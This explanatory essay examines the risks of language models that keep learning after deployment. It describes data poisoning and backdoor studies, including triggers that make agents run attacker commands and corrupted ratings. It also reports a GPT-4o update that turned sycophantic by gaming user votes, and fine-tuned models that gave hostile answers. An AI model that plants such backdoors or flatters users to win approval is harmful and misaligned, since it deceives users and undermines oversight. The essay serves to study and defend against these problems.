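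The lab rewrote the calculations to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. The new method was slower. In a separate test with a smaller model on one chip, generating 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the new method and 42 seconds with an improved one. The lab had put little effort into making it faster. Less than two weeks later, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced that SGLang, software for serving models, could also produce identical answers whatever the batch size. Identical answers also require the same type of chip and the same software version, which a provider with several kinds of hardware may not guarantee.

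Most businesses can accept answers that vary if the odds of an error stay the same. With fixed weights, the insurer can run its test claims many times, estimate how often the model errs, and expect a similar rate next month. If the weights change, the error rate can change too.

### Three bugs in one month

Faults in the serving software can also change a model's answers while its weights stay fixed. Between August and early September 2025, Claude users complained of worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced the problem to three separate bugs.

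The first began on 5 August and sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer texts. At first it affected 0.8% of the model's requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread its traffic increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users active in that period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server, so some people had many bad answers and others none.

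The second bug, which began on 25 August, sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so Thai or Chinese characters could appear in the middle of an English answer. The third was in the software that prepares code for Google's TPU chips. To save time, Claude's servers used an approximate method to find the most likely tokens, and the bug sometimes made that method return completely wrong ones. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the problem until 26 August, when Anthropic removed the workaround because it thought it had fixed the underlying cause.

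Anthropic took weeks to find the faults. Its tests missed the decline that users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and the symptoms differed between platforms. Anthropic deployed the fix for the first bug on 4 September, 30 days after the bug appeared.

The weights did not cause any of the three faults, but keeping them fixed made the causes easier to find. If Anthropic had released new weights every five hours, as Cursor does, it would have shipped 144 checkpoints in those 30 days. Each would have been another possible cause, and engineers would have had to test old checkpoints on the current servers to rule them out. A developer that updates continuously can run these tests if it keeps every checkpoint, but it will need better monitoring than Anthropic had in 2025.

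### What a customer loses in an upgrade

If each customer had its own weights, retiring a model would also take away what the model had learned from that customer. OpenAI's remaining fine-tuning customers will face this loss when their base models shut down. In 2025, Microsoft's *Model retirements*, which covers the OpenAI models on its Azure cloud, listed a separate schedule for fine-tuned models, but those models still had retirement dates.

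A customer cannot simply move an adapter's learned weights to the next model. Suppose two networks give identical answers but keep their units in a different order. Where a layer in the old network receives a list of numbers *x*, the same layer in the new one receives *Px*, the same numbers reordered. An adapter trained on the old network should add *B*(*Ax*), but in the new one it adds *B*(*APx*), which is a correction for the wrong inputs. An engineer who knew the new order could repair the adapter, but separately trained models differ in much more than the order of their units, so there is usually no exact repair.

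If the new model was built by training the old one further, an adapter may still work to some degree, though the customer would have to test it. Otherwise, the developer has two main ways to rebuild what the old model learned. It can train the new model on the original examples, if it kept them and is still allowed to use them, or on the old model's answers to many questions. The second method also copies the old model's mistakes, misses anything the questions don't cover, and has to be done before the old model shuts down, which at Anthropic could mean within 60 days.

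Written notes and prompts are much easier to move to a new model, but their effect can change. In the 2023 study, asking GPT-4 to work step by step raised its accuracy on prime numbers by 24 percentage points in March but only 0.1 in June. The insurer may therefore have to rewrite its prompt after an upgrade.

Customers would also be more reluctant to upgrade from a model whose weights had learned about them, and some people already become attached to a model that has learned nothing about them. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in 2025, it removed older models and then restored access, according to LPCentre's *OpenAI Ends ChatGPT Four API*. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* describes a passionate movement of users who wanted to keep GPT-4o. One critic quoted there saw the campaign as a sign of the model's faults, arguing that GPT-4o was so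 good at pleasing people that they resisted its retirement.

The objections to GPT-4o's retirement are evidence that users were attached to a version of the model, not that they valued weights adapted to them. Everyone who used a given version had the same weights, and whatever it "remembered" about a person came from text that the software supplied. Users objected to losing a familiar manner, though they had accepted some changes, since OpenAI updated GPT-4o several times while it was available. If a model's weights had adapted to one person over a year, that person would probably find its retirement harder to accept.

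### A fixed version beside a moving one

Many customers don't demand stability. Most people who use ChatGPT or Gemini never choose a snapshot, and the companies change those products without asking them. Many users also want a model that knows about recent events.

Staying on an old version also means keeping its faults. "How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?" (2023) found that a well-known jailbreak got GPT-4 to answer 78% of a set of improper questions in March and 31% in June. A customer who stayed on the March snapshot to keep its software working remained more vulnerable to that jailbreak. Providers eventually retire every snapshot, so customers already have to adapt to new models every year or two, and they mostly need control over when they switch.

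Developers already meet both demands by selling a fixed version alongside one that changes. OpenAI could train the model behind chat-latest on live use, leave its existing snapshots alone, and release a new snapshot of that model every few months. Businesses could test their software on the changing version before the next snapshot came out. The developer would have to run two models, but with millions of users on each it could still fill its batches. Customers' need for stability is therefore a weak reason to freeze every model, though it is a good reason to keep selling snapshots.

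In a version that keeps training after deployment, knowledge could change between announced releases. Suppose the model learns a wrong drug dosage from users on Tuesday and an update corrects it on Thursday. A clinic that relied on Wednesday's answer could not reproduce it on Friday, and no release note would mention the error, because developers cannot list everything that a round of training has taught a model. If the software had retrieved the dosage from a document, the clinic could have logged the document and checked it.

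A developer could reduce this problem by numbering every checkpoint, attaching the number to each answer and keeping the old files. If each checkpoint is 1 TB and a new one is saved every five hours, a year of them would take up about 1.75 petabytes, which a large company could afford to store. The developer would only need to load an old checkpoint when a customer needed to investigate an answer. The clinic could then find out which version gave the wrong dosage, but it would still have to notice the mistake itself.

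## Poisoned data, bad feedback and private information

Training a model on its conversations lets any user change its weights indirectly, by typing text that later becomes a training example. If the model learns a wrong drug dosage this way, the user may have made an honest mistake or may have planted the error. Engineers call deliberately planting such examples data poisoning.

### How poisoning differs from a hostile prompt

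People already attack frozen models through their input. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email, and an assistant that reads it may follow them. The attack affects only the sessions in which an assistant reads the text. Goedecke points out that the attacker also has to hope the assistant has access to something valuable at that moment.

He calls the equivalent attack on a learning model "weights injection" and considers it much scarier. The attacker could plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, in as many models as possible and then wait. If one of those models gained the power to make payments six months later, the backdoor could take effect then.

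| | Hostile prompt | Corrupted saved note | Poisoned shared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long it lasts | Usually one session | Until someone deletes the note | Until further training or a rollback removes it |
| Whom it reaches | People whose sessions read the text | Everyone whose software loads the note | Every user of the model |
| How to remove it | Start a new session | Find and delete the note | Retrain, or restore an older checkpoint |

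The middle column matters because many systems now learn by revising text around a frozen model. *When Feedback Becomes a Backdoor* (2026) examines a system in which software edits a written "skill" based on scored attempts at a task, and warns that corrupted feedback can plant a backdoor in the skill too. Freezing the weights does not prevent this, though a person can at least read the skill.

Freezing does not fully protect a model's weights from poisoned data, because developers pretrain models on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. But Anthropic argues that attackers' main obstacle is getting text they control into the training data. Training a deployed model on its users' conversations would remove much of that obstacle.

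### The 250-document experiment

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) reported the largest poisoning experiment up to that time. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. Half of the models received about 20 tokens of clean text per weight, a common rule for efficient training, so the largest of these read over 20 times as much text as the smallest. The other half, all from the two smallest sizes, received half or double that amount. The researchers mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

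Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For the largest model, which trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length used here. In the experiment, 250 documents were enough at every model size, though they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. The trigger raised perplexity, the researchers' measure of damage, by more than 200, and a rise of 50 already means visibly worse text. With 100 documents, the attack failed.

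A plausible reason is that if the trigger appears only in the poisoned text, training on billions of tokens of clean text doesn't teach the model to respond to it differently.

The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is closer to how a product would learn from its users. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. A given number of poisoned examples worked about as well among 100,000 clean examples as among 1,000. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's public service, behaved similarly. A developer therefore cannot count on data from many honest users to dilute poisoned data from a few dishonest ones.

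The pretraining result covers only a backdoor that produces gibberish, which is a nuisance rather than a danger. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour, and frontier models may have around a hundred times as many weights as the largest model in the study. The researchers also did not test whether the backdoor survived realistic post-training. When they kept training a different model on clean text, a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German slowly weakened.

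A follow-up a year later, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), tested a more dangerous behaviour and included post-training. Hu, Hu and colleagues trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then used clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer through typed commands. The backdoor was meant to make an agent run a command of the attacker's choice.

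It survived, and it worked better in larger models. With a trigger that could occur naturally in a user's own request, the largest model produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 13.1% for the smallest. With a trigger that the attacker had to place in the agent's reading material, the largest model's figure was only 10.5%. Counting one success in 32 makes the attack look more reliable than it is. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the share of prompts with at least one success is

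1 − (1 − *p*)³²

A share of 92.7% corresponds to a *p* of only about 8%, which is enough for an attacker who can wait for many users to encounter the trigger.

The poisoned models scored within a point of clean ones on general ability after pretraining, and almost never produced the command without a trigger. They would have passed a release test of ordinary skills. But 0.1% of this training data is 100 million tokens, far more than Souly and colleagues needed. When only one token in 200,000 was poisoned, about 500,000 tokens in total, the attack on the largest model still sometimes succeeded. Nobody has shown publicly how these results carry over to a frontier model.

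### Poisoning by rating

Many chatbots let users rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and developers can use those votes in post-training. Users can manipulate this training by influencing what the model says and then voting for the answers that suit them, though they have less direct control than if developers trained on what they write.

In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues simulated this with two open models of 7 billion weights. In the main test, the model trained on 2,000 rated answers, 200 of them from an attacker trying to insert false knowledge of an invented animal. Given a true and a false statement about the animal, the model chose the false one 65% of the time, up from 5%. For a piece of fake financial news, the figure rose from 34% to about 81%, and it was still 73% with 100 malicious ratings among 10,000 honest ones. The researchers suggest that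 the malicious ratings all push the model in one direction, and that honest ratings on other subjects don't counteract them.

The attack was much weaker when the model answered in its own words. With up to 5,000 ratings, it went back to its original answers about the animal and the news. Even when half of 10,000 ratings were malicious, only 16% of its answers contained the false claim. Insecure programming was easier to teach, and the model used the unsafe pattern in 60% of its programs. It could already write that pattern and only had to be trained to use it more often, whereas the animal was new to it. With a second common training method, the model made the false choice in only about 11% of multiple-choice tests.

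The researchers used small models and could not test the safeguards a company might use. Still, their results suggest that a developer should worry more about votes that make a bad habit more common than about votes that teach a new falsehood. Other researchers have studied attackers with more control over the ratings. In 2023, Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr showed that corrupted preference labels could plant a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers in general. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) analyses corrupted labels mathematically and finds, on a public set of human preferences, that an attack's success depends strongly on the conditions of training.

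### What Tay learned

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the usual warning against letting a model learn from the public. Microsoft launched it on Twitter on 23 March 2016, advertising that it would get smarter the more people chatted with it. Within 16 hours, the company took it offline because it had posted racist messages and praised Hitler. Many reporters concluded that Tay had learned hatred from its users. According to BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi*, it absorbed their abuse as part of its learning process.

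Much of the worst output had a simpler cause. Tay would repeat a user's words on request. Fortune (2016) reported that Microsoft had designed it to repeat users' statements to keep them talking. The blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) traced the attack through posts on the message board 4chan. People there began trying to provoke Tay at about 11:00, with little success, and someone found the repeat command at about 16:50. The blog first said that the repeated phrases had entered Tay's language system and shaped its later answers, but withdrew the claim after finding no evidence for it, though it had no access to Tay's code.

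Repetition does not explain all of Tay's replies. When one user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered that it was made up. Outsiders cannot tell whether that reply came from something Tay learned that day or from text Microsoft had used to build it.

Tay is therefore weak evidence that strangers can retrain a model in an afternoon, though it is better evidence that they will try and that a crowd may find a weakness in less than six hours. The same blog quotes a programmer whose chatbot turned racist within a day or two of its launch. Judging by the logs, one abusive user was responsible, and months later the bot still made occasional racist remarks. This account is unverified, but it fits the popular story about Tay better than the known facts about Tay do.

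### GPT-4o in April 2025

Honest users can also make a model worse. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began sending ChatGPT users a new version of GPT-4o, its default model at the time. This was a shared update, and OpenAI counted five major ones since the model's launch the previous May. The new version was sycophantic, or too eager to please. VentureBeat reported that it praised almost any idea and even supported delusions and destructive plans. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

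OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes as a reward signal in reinforcement learning, alongside signals for qualities such as accuracy and safety. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

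A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose training scores each answer as

total reward = (1 − *w*) × main score + *w* × predicted user approval

For example, a candid answer might have a main score of 0.8 and an approval score of 0.4, while a flattering one has 0.6 and 0.9. The combined score gives approval a weight of *w* and the main score a weight of 1 − *w*. If *w* is 0.1, the candid answer scores higher, 0.76 to 0.63. If *w* is 0.4, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.64, and training makes flattery more common. The flattering answer scores higher whenever *w* is above about 0.29, even though every user has voted honestly.

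The update generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests, including those of behaviour. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares the results, people seemed to like the model. The safety tests concentrated on harm that a malicious user might cause, and no test in the release process measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable test results than to the testers' impressions and launched the model.

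The A/B test was a poor check on this fault because OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, which were also used in training. A model that had learned to win votes would do well on the test, however it won them. This is a form of reward hacking, which Cursor also encountered when it trained Composer on live use.

OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April and monitored the model over the weekend. By Sunday something was clearly wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. That took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

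It then promised to block launches over concerns such as deception and personality even when A/B tests looked good, to add tests for sycophancy, and to give more weight to testers' impressions. It also said it would announce even subtle updates. It had not announced this one in advance because it expected little to change.

The episode lasted less than a week because OpenAI had a good checkpoint to return to and had made one distinct change. If it had been training on votes and releasing a new version every five hours, about 14 more versions would have appeared between Thursday's launch and Sunday. Each might have learned from users' votes in favor of the previous version's flattery.

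### When a small lesson spreads

The GPT-4o update changed the model's manner towards almost everyone. Training on a much narrower subject can also have broad effects, including on safety. Training on ten examples of absolute obedience removed Llama 2's refusals, and other teams have found the same weakness in other models. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues got a similar result with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. They also found that fine-tuning models on harmless instructions weakened refusals, though to a lesser extent. A company that trained an assistant on its customer emails could therefore make it less safe, even if none of the emails were harmful.

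Jan Betley and colleagues reported a stranger effect in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, sometimes arguing that AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the researchers changed the examples so that users asked for insecure code for a security class. The code was the same, so the model had apparently learned something more general from the deception, perhaps that it was an assistant that harms people.

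This makes the insecure code in Hillel and colleagues' experiment more worrying. They checked that the model had kept its general knowledge, but a knowledge test would not detect a change in its character. Nobody knows whether malicious votes for bad code could cause such a change.

Safety is vulnerable in this way because, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative puts it, there is no "firewall" between the weights that make a model safe and those that make it capable. The initiative also describes how a model could become more dangerous through legitimate use. If a coding assistant learned from conversations with security researchers about vulnerabilities, it would get better at exploiting them, and tests run before release would underestimate its hacking ability. One of the initiative's proposals is to separate a stable part of the network, which would hold the safety behaviour, from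 a part that can learn. Developers would first need a reliable way to keep the learning part from overriding the stable one.

### Private text in shared weights

Even honest and accurate conversations create a problem when used for training, because people tell chatbots about illnesses, lawsuits and unpublished accounts. Training raises the probability of the exact words in its examples, so a model can learn to reproduce them, which researchers call memorisation. In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2 to reproduce hundreds of passages from its training data, some with names, phone numbers and email addresses. Some of the passages had appeared in only one document. Later experiments showed that larger models memorise more, and that repetition in the training data makes memorisation much more likely.

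A model can reveal a private record even if it doesn't predict every token with certainty. Suppose someone types the opening words of a record, and the model gives each of the next 20 tokens a 90% chance. It will reproduce the rest of the record in about 12% of attempts, so that person might need only eight tries.

A developer can measure this risk with canaries, random strings that it adds to the training data on purpose. After training, it ranks the canary among all the strings of the same form according to how probable the model finds each one. Carlini and colleagues defined a canary's exposure in 2019 as

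exposure = log₂(number of possible strings) − log₂(rank of the canary)

A random nine-digit canary has a billion possible values. If the model assigns the canary a higher probability than any other value, its exposure is about 30. If the model has learned nothing about it, the canary will typically rank near the middle, with an exposure of about 1. A developer could put new canaries into the training data for every update and reject the checkpoint if their exposure was high. This would catch a general tendency to memorise, but it would not show which customers' secrets the model had stored.

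When a model's shared weights are updated on customer conversations, one customer's secret can reach another. A document store can limit each file to authorized users, but weights have no such permissions. If the model were trained on a draft merger agreement that a lawyer had pasted in, a rival firm could in principle extract its terms. Training only on the model's own answers would reduce the risk but not remove it, since answers often repeat details from the question.

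Per-customer weights keep the agreement inside the lawyer's firm, but private information can still leak between employees. If the personnel department's salary list were used to train the firm's adapter, any employee who used the adapter might be able to extract it. With a within-session update, only the person who supplied a secret can extract it, as long as the software discards the changes afterwards.

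### Why deletion is hard

A developer cannot delete a fact from a model's weights the way it can delete a document from a database. A single training example may slightly change billions of weights, and every later training step starts from the changed weights. Subtracting the original change would therefore not produce the model that would have existed without that example.

To remove an example's influence exactly, the developer would have to return to a checkpoint from before the example and repeat all the later training without it. This may be practical for recent updates. Under the earlier assumptions, training on a 1% sample of traffic took 6 × 10²² operations a day. Repeating 90 days of it would take 5.4 × 10²⁴, about 1% of a full training run, and the developer could handle a month's deletion requests together. But to remove one person's conversations, it would have to keep everyone's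 sampled conversations for 90 days, and it would have to test the new checkpoint. If the information was in the pretraining data, exact deletion would mean repeating the entire run.

Cheaper methods, known as unlearning, train the existing model to stop producing the information, but they often hide it instead of removing it. In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger applied several of these methods to facts that models had learned in pretraining. Retraining the models on some of those facts recovered 88% of their pre-unlearning accuracy on the others. Zheng and colleagues had seen the same pattern with invented biographies that their model seemed to forget.

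Rounding a model's weights to compress it can also bring the information back. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues found in 2024 that, after a group of unlearning methods, models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget, and 83% once compressed to 4 bits. Those methods try to preserve the model's other abilities, so they change each weight very little, and many weights round to the same values as before. A developer could run a deletion test on the full-precision model, pass it, and then deploy a compressed version that still contains the information.

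Keeping every old checkpoint of a model helps a clinic trace a wrong answer, but if a patient wants her record erased, the developer has to delete or repair every checkpoint that contains it. Smaller models trained on those checkpoints' answers may also hold the record. Privacy law can require deletion, but it doesn't specify how to do it.

### Which defences protect which design

No single defence deals with attackers, flattery and private text together, and most work for only some of the three designs.

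| Defence | Shared update | Per-customer weights | Within-session update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | Useful, but misses poison that looks ordinary | Useful against harmful examples | Must happen during the session |
| Limits on each account | Useful against a lone attacker | Little use, because few people supply the data | Little use |
| Delayed training | Useful, at the cost of slower learning | Possible, if the customer can wait | Impossible |
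| Isolation | Unavailable | Protects other customers | Protects other users |
| Rollback | Works once someone finds the fault | Works for each adapter separately | Automatic if the software discards the changes |

Filtering works best on things with a recognisable form, such as phone numbers, passwords and instructions for violence. If a filter caught 99% of poisoned examples, an attacker would need to submit 100 times as many. But Hu and colleagues planted their backdoor most effectively with text that read like ordinary documents, which is hard to tell from honest writing. Filters can also miss personal information, such as a remark about "the only dentist in the village", which identifies someone without naming them.

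Because the number of poisoned examples has been found to matter more than their share of the data, it helps to limit how many examples each account can contribute. The limit has to apply over months, since a user who contributes five examples to each update could contribute 200 over 40 updates, which would take little more than a week at Cursor's pace. People with many accounts can get around the limit, so developers also need to look for accounts that behave alike.

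Differential privacy is a stricter version of the same idea. During training, the developer caps how far any one person's data can move the weights and adds random noise. For any set of possible results *S*, it can then guarantee that

P(result in *S* with her data) ≤ *e*^*ε* × P(result in *S* without her data) + *δ*

If *ε* is 1 and *δ* is tiny, including her data can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely. This protects her privacy well, but the bound for a group of *k* people grows to *e*^(*kε*), so it gives almost no guarantee against 200 cooperating accounts. Differential privacy also makes it difficult to learn anything that only one person knows, which is often what people want from continual learning. The noise that hides secrets would also hide the programmer's correction about pnpm.

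Delaying updates gives the developer time to find suspicious accounts before their conversations reach the weights. Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the poisoned text first, and the defender can then inspect both the data and the trained model. Continual learning weakens this advantage because an attacker could check the live model after each update to see whether the poison had worked, and try again if it had not. More frequent updates give the attacker more attempts and the defender less time to deal with each one.

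Isolating each customer's adapter protects other customers, but outsiders can still poison an adapter that learns from the emails and web pages the assistant reads. A customer who wanted help with a weapon could also try to train the refusals out of a private copy, where no other user would notice. Developers that sell private weights therefore have to treat customers as possible attackers, filter their training data, and keep separate safety classifiers that customers cannot retrain.

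Rollback worked for GPT-4o because the fault was obvious within days. A backdoor might go unnoticed for months, and the developer would then have to work out which checkpoint was the last clean one. If the poisoned data had arrived 90 days earlier, rolling back would discard everything the model had learned since. A developer that had recorded which examples went into each update could redo the updates without the attacker's examples, provided it had also been allowed to keep the conversations.

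## Legal responsibility for a model that keeps learning

The law has few settled answers about whether a developer may keep users' conversations, or who is liable when an update trained on them injures someone. Many of the rules assume that a company finishes a product before selling it. In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, the law professor Wilf-Townsend (2025) argues that these rules fit badly with a model that changes with use, because an audit before release can't describe what the model later becomes.

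### Software as a product in Europe

The most direct rules on products that keep learning are in the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, which covers liability for defective products. Liability is strict, so an injured person must prove a defect, the damage and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

As of 4 December 2026, the new rules do not yet apply. They will cover products that reach the EU market from 9 December. Products that reached it earlier will stay under the 1985 directive. The original wording was "after 9 December", but the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) moved the start one day earlier.

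Software counts as a product under the directive whether it runs on a user's own device or in the cloud, and the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. A free chatbot is covered if a company offers it in the course of business. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of data not used for work. Financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy are not grounds for a claim on their own. An insurer whose claims software stopped working after a model update would have to rely on its contract.

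The directive does not treat information as a product, so it is unclear whether it covers harmful advice from a chatbot. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian newspaper column that mistakenly recommended applying grated horseradish to the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader was hurt, but the court held that bad advice does not make a newspaper a defective product. A chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose also causes harm through advice people choose to follow, but software generates that advice, and a fault in the software may be why it is wrong. No court has decided this question under the new directive. Liability is much clearer when an AI agent deletes someone's family photographs.

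### Which countries are ready

A directive takes effect through national laws, and the 27 member states have until 9 December to pass theirs. According to a survey by the law firm Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by late summer, and twelve other states had drafts. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025), a tracker updated in August 2026, also lists Lithuania as finished, but Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) still listed it as unfinished in November. Germany published its act on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026).

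At least four states are therefore ready, but Austria is not among them. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) found no government bill on the parliament's website on 4 December, three weeks after consultation on the draft closed.

In a state that misses the deadline, an injured person usually can't enforce the directive against a private company, because directives bind governments. She would have to sue under existing national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as the law's wording allows.

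Great Britain has not changed its law. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, is consulting until 14 January 2027 on treating software and AI as products, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

The EU had also planned a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, but the European Commission withdrew it in the second half of 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). Some lawmakers want to revive such rules, but the parliament's centrist parties disagree over them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). For now, national law decides the claims that the product directive leaves out.

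### Defects that appear after release

A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider how any ability to keep learning affects that safety. One of the directive's recitals (introductory paragraphs that guide courts) adds that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable if that behaviour causes harm.

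Manufacturers normally have a defence if they can show that the defect probably arose after they released the product. They lose it when the defect comes from software, an update, a missing safety update or a substantial modification within their control. The ability to send updates is enough to count as control, so a developer that serves a model from its own machines keeps control until it retires the model. Eversheds Sutherland therefore expects manufacturers to be liable for defects that arise from continuous learning under their control.

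A developer that freezes its model doesn't get this defence back, since it could still send an update. Freezing does give it better evidence, because it can run a disputed question on the same model again. A developer whose model changes every five hours needs the right checkpoint to do that. If it fails to disclose relevant evidence that it holds, the court must presume that the product was defective. In Germany, courts can also order suppliers and other third parties to disclose evidence, according to A&O Shearman.

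Another defence covers defects that nobody could have discovered, even with the most advanced scientific knowledge accessible while the manufacturer controlled the product. This defence would probably fail if a developer released an update after a few hours of automated tests and a known two-week evaluation would have caught the fault. Finland excludes the defence, according to Reed Smith.

A large enough change turns a product into a new one. Where product-safety law sets no threshold of its own, the directive treats a modification as substantial if it meets two conditions:

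- it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee
- it creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

A recital confirms that continuous learning can cause a substantial change, which restarts the ten-year limit on claims. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* notes that a change after the start date may also bring an older product under the new rules. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic announced in November 2026, would stay under the old law while frozen, but might come under the new one if later training changed it substantially. These rules are a weak reason to keep a model frozen, because developers retire most versions within two years.

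It is unclear how courts would treat many small changes. At one update every five hours, a developer would issue about 1,750 versions a year, and together they might increase the risk noticeably even if no single one did. A developer could describe the planned learning in its first risk assessment and argue that it foresaw the changes. That might stop the updated model from counting as a new product, but the developer would still be liable for any defect in software it controls.

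### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates companies before anyone is hurt and relies on fines instead of compensation. Its strictest rules concern high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. Before selling one, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a documented check that the system meets the Act's requirements. It must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, which the Act defines as an unplanned change that affects compliance, or one that changes the system's intended purpose.

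The Act makes an exception for learning, under which changes do not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them during the first assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. For example, a company that sells software for sorting job applications could specify that it will retrain the model every month on new hiring decisions and release a version only if its error rates for men and women stay within a stated limit. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts similar plans for medical devices that use AI.

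Listing in advance what a model might learn suits a narrow system whose job and errors the provider can measure. The provider of a general assistant would struggle to list what the assistant might learn from millions of people.

The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning to remove, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs become material for later training. If the software rejects older applicants, the company never sees how well they would have done, and next month's data appear to confirm the rejections.

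These high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety approval.

Duties for general-purpose models, which include frontier models, have applied since August 2025. Developers must document these models and must assess and reduce serious risks from the most powerful ones. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after starting its main pretraining run as part of the same model's life. The existing duties would therefore apply to a shared update, which would not count as a new model.

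Another company that modifies the model becomes a provider, with duties of its own, if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the threshold is about 1.7 × 10²⁶. Training an adapter on three million tokens, for a model with 100 billion active parameters, takes about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations, roughly a hundred-millionth of the threshold. Hardly any customer that tunes a frontier model will come near the threshold, even if the tuning changes the model's behaviour a lot.

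Wilf-Townsend criticises this kind of rule more broadly. Lawmakers use training compute as a rough proxy for what a model can do, and the proxy becomes less reliable if each user's copy gains abilities after release. The guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means.

### American statutes and lawsuits

California's frontier model law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026 to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law doesn't define that phrase, but the largest developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial.

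California's law does not define the threshold for reporting an updated model, so a developer that updated its model every five hours could choose one that required a report every few months, or one that small updates never reached. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but has no statutory definition to enforce. New York's RAISE Act, which was amended in 2026 and now largely follows California's approach, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Neither law lets an injured person sue for compensation.

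People who say a chatbot harmed them have relied on law that predates chatbots. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother in Florida sued the company behind a role-playing chatbot after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge allowed her product-liability claims to proceed where they concerned the app's design and not the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case produced no final ruling. In August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in California, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. Their claims include defective design, failure to warn and negligence.

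In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia decided a smaller case, in which Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after flying. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and ordered the airline to pay him about 650 Canadian dollars plus interest and fees.

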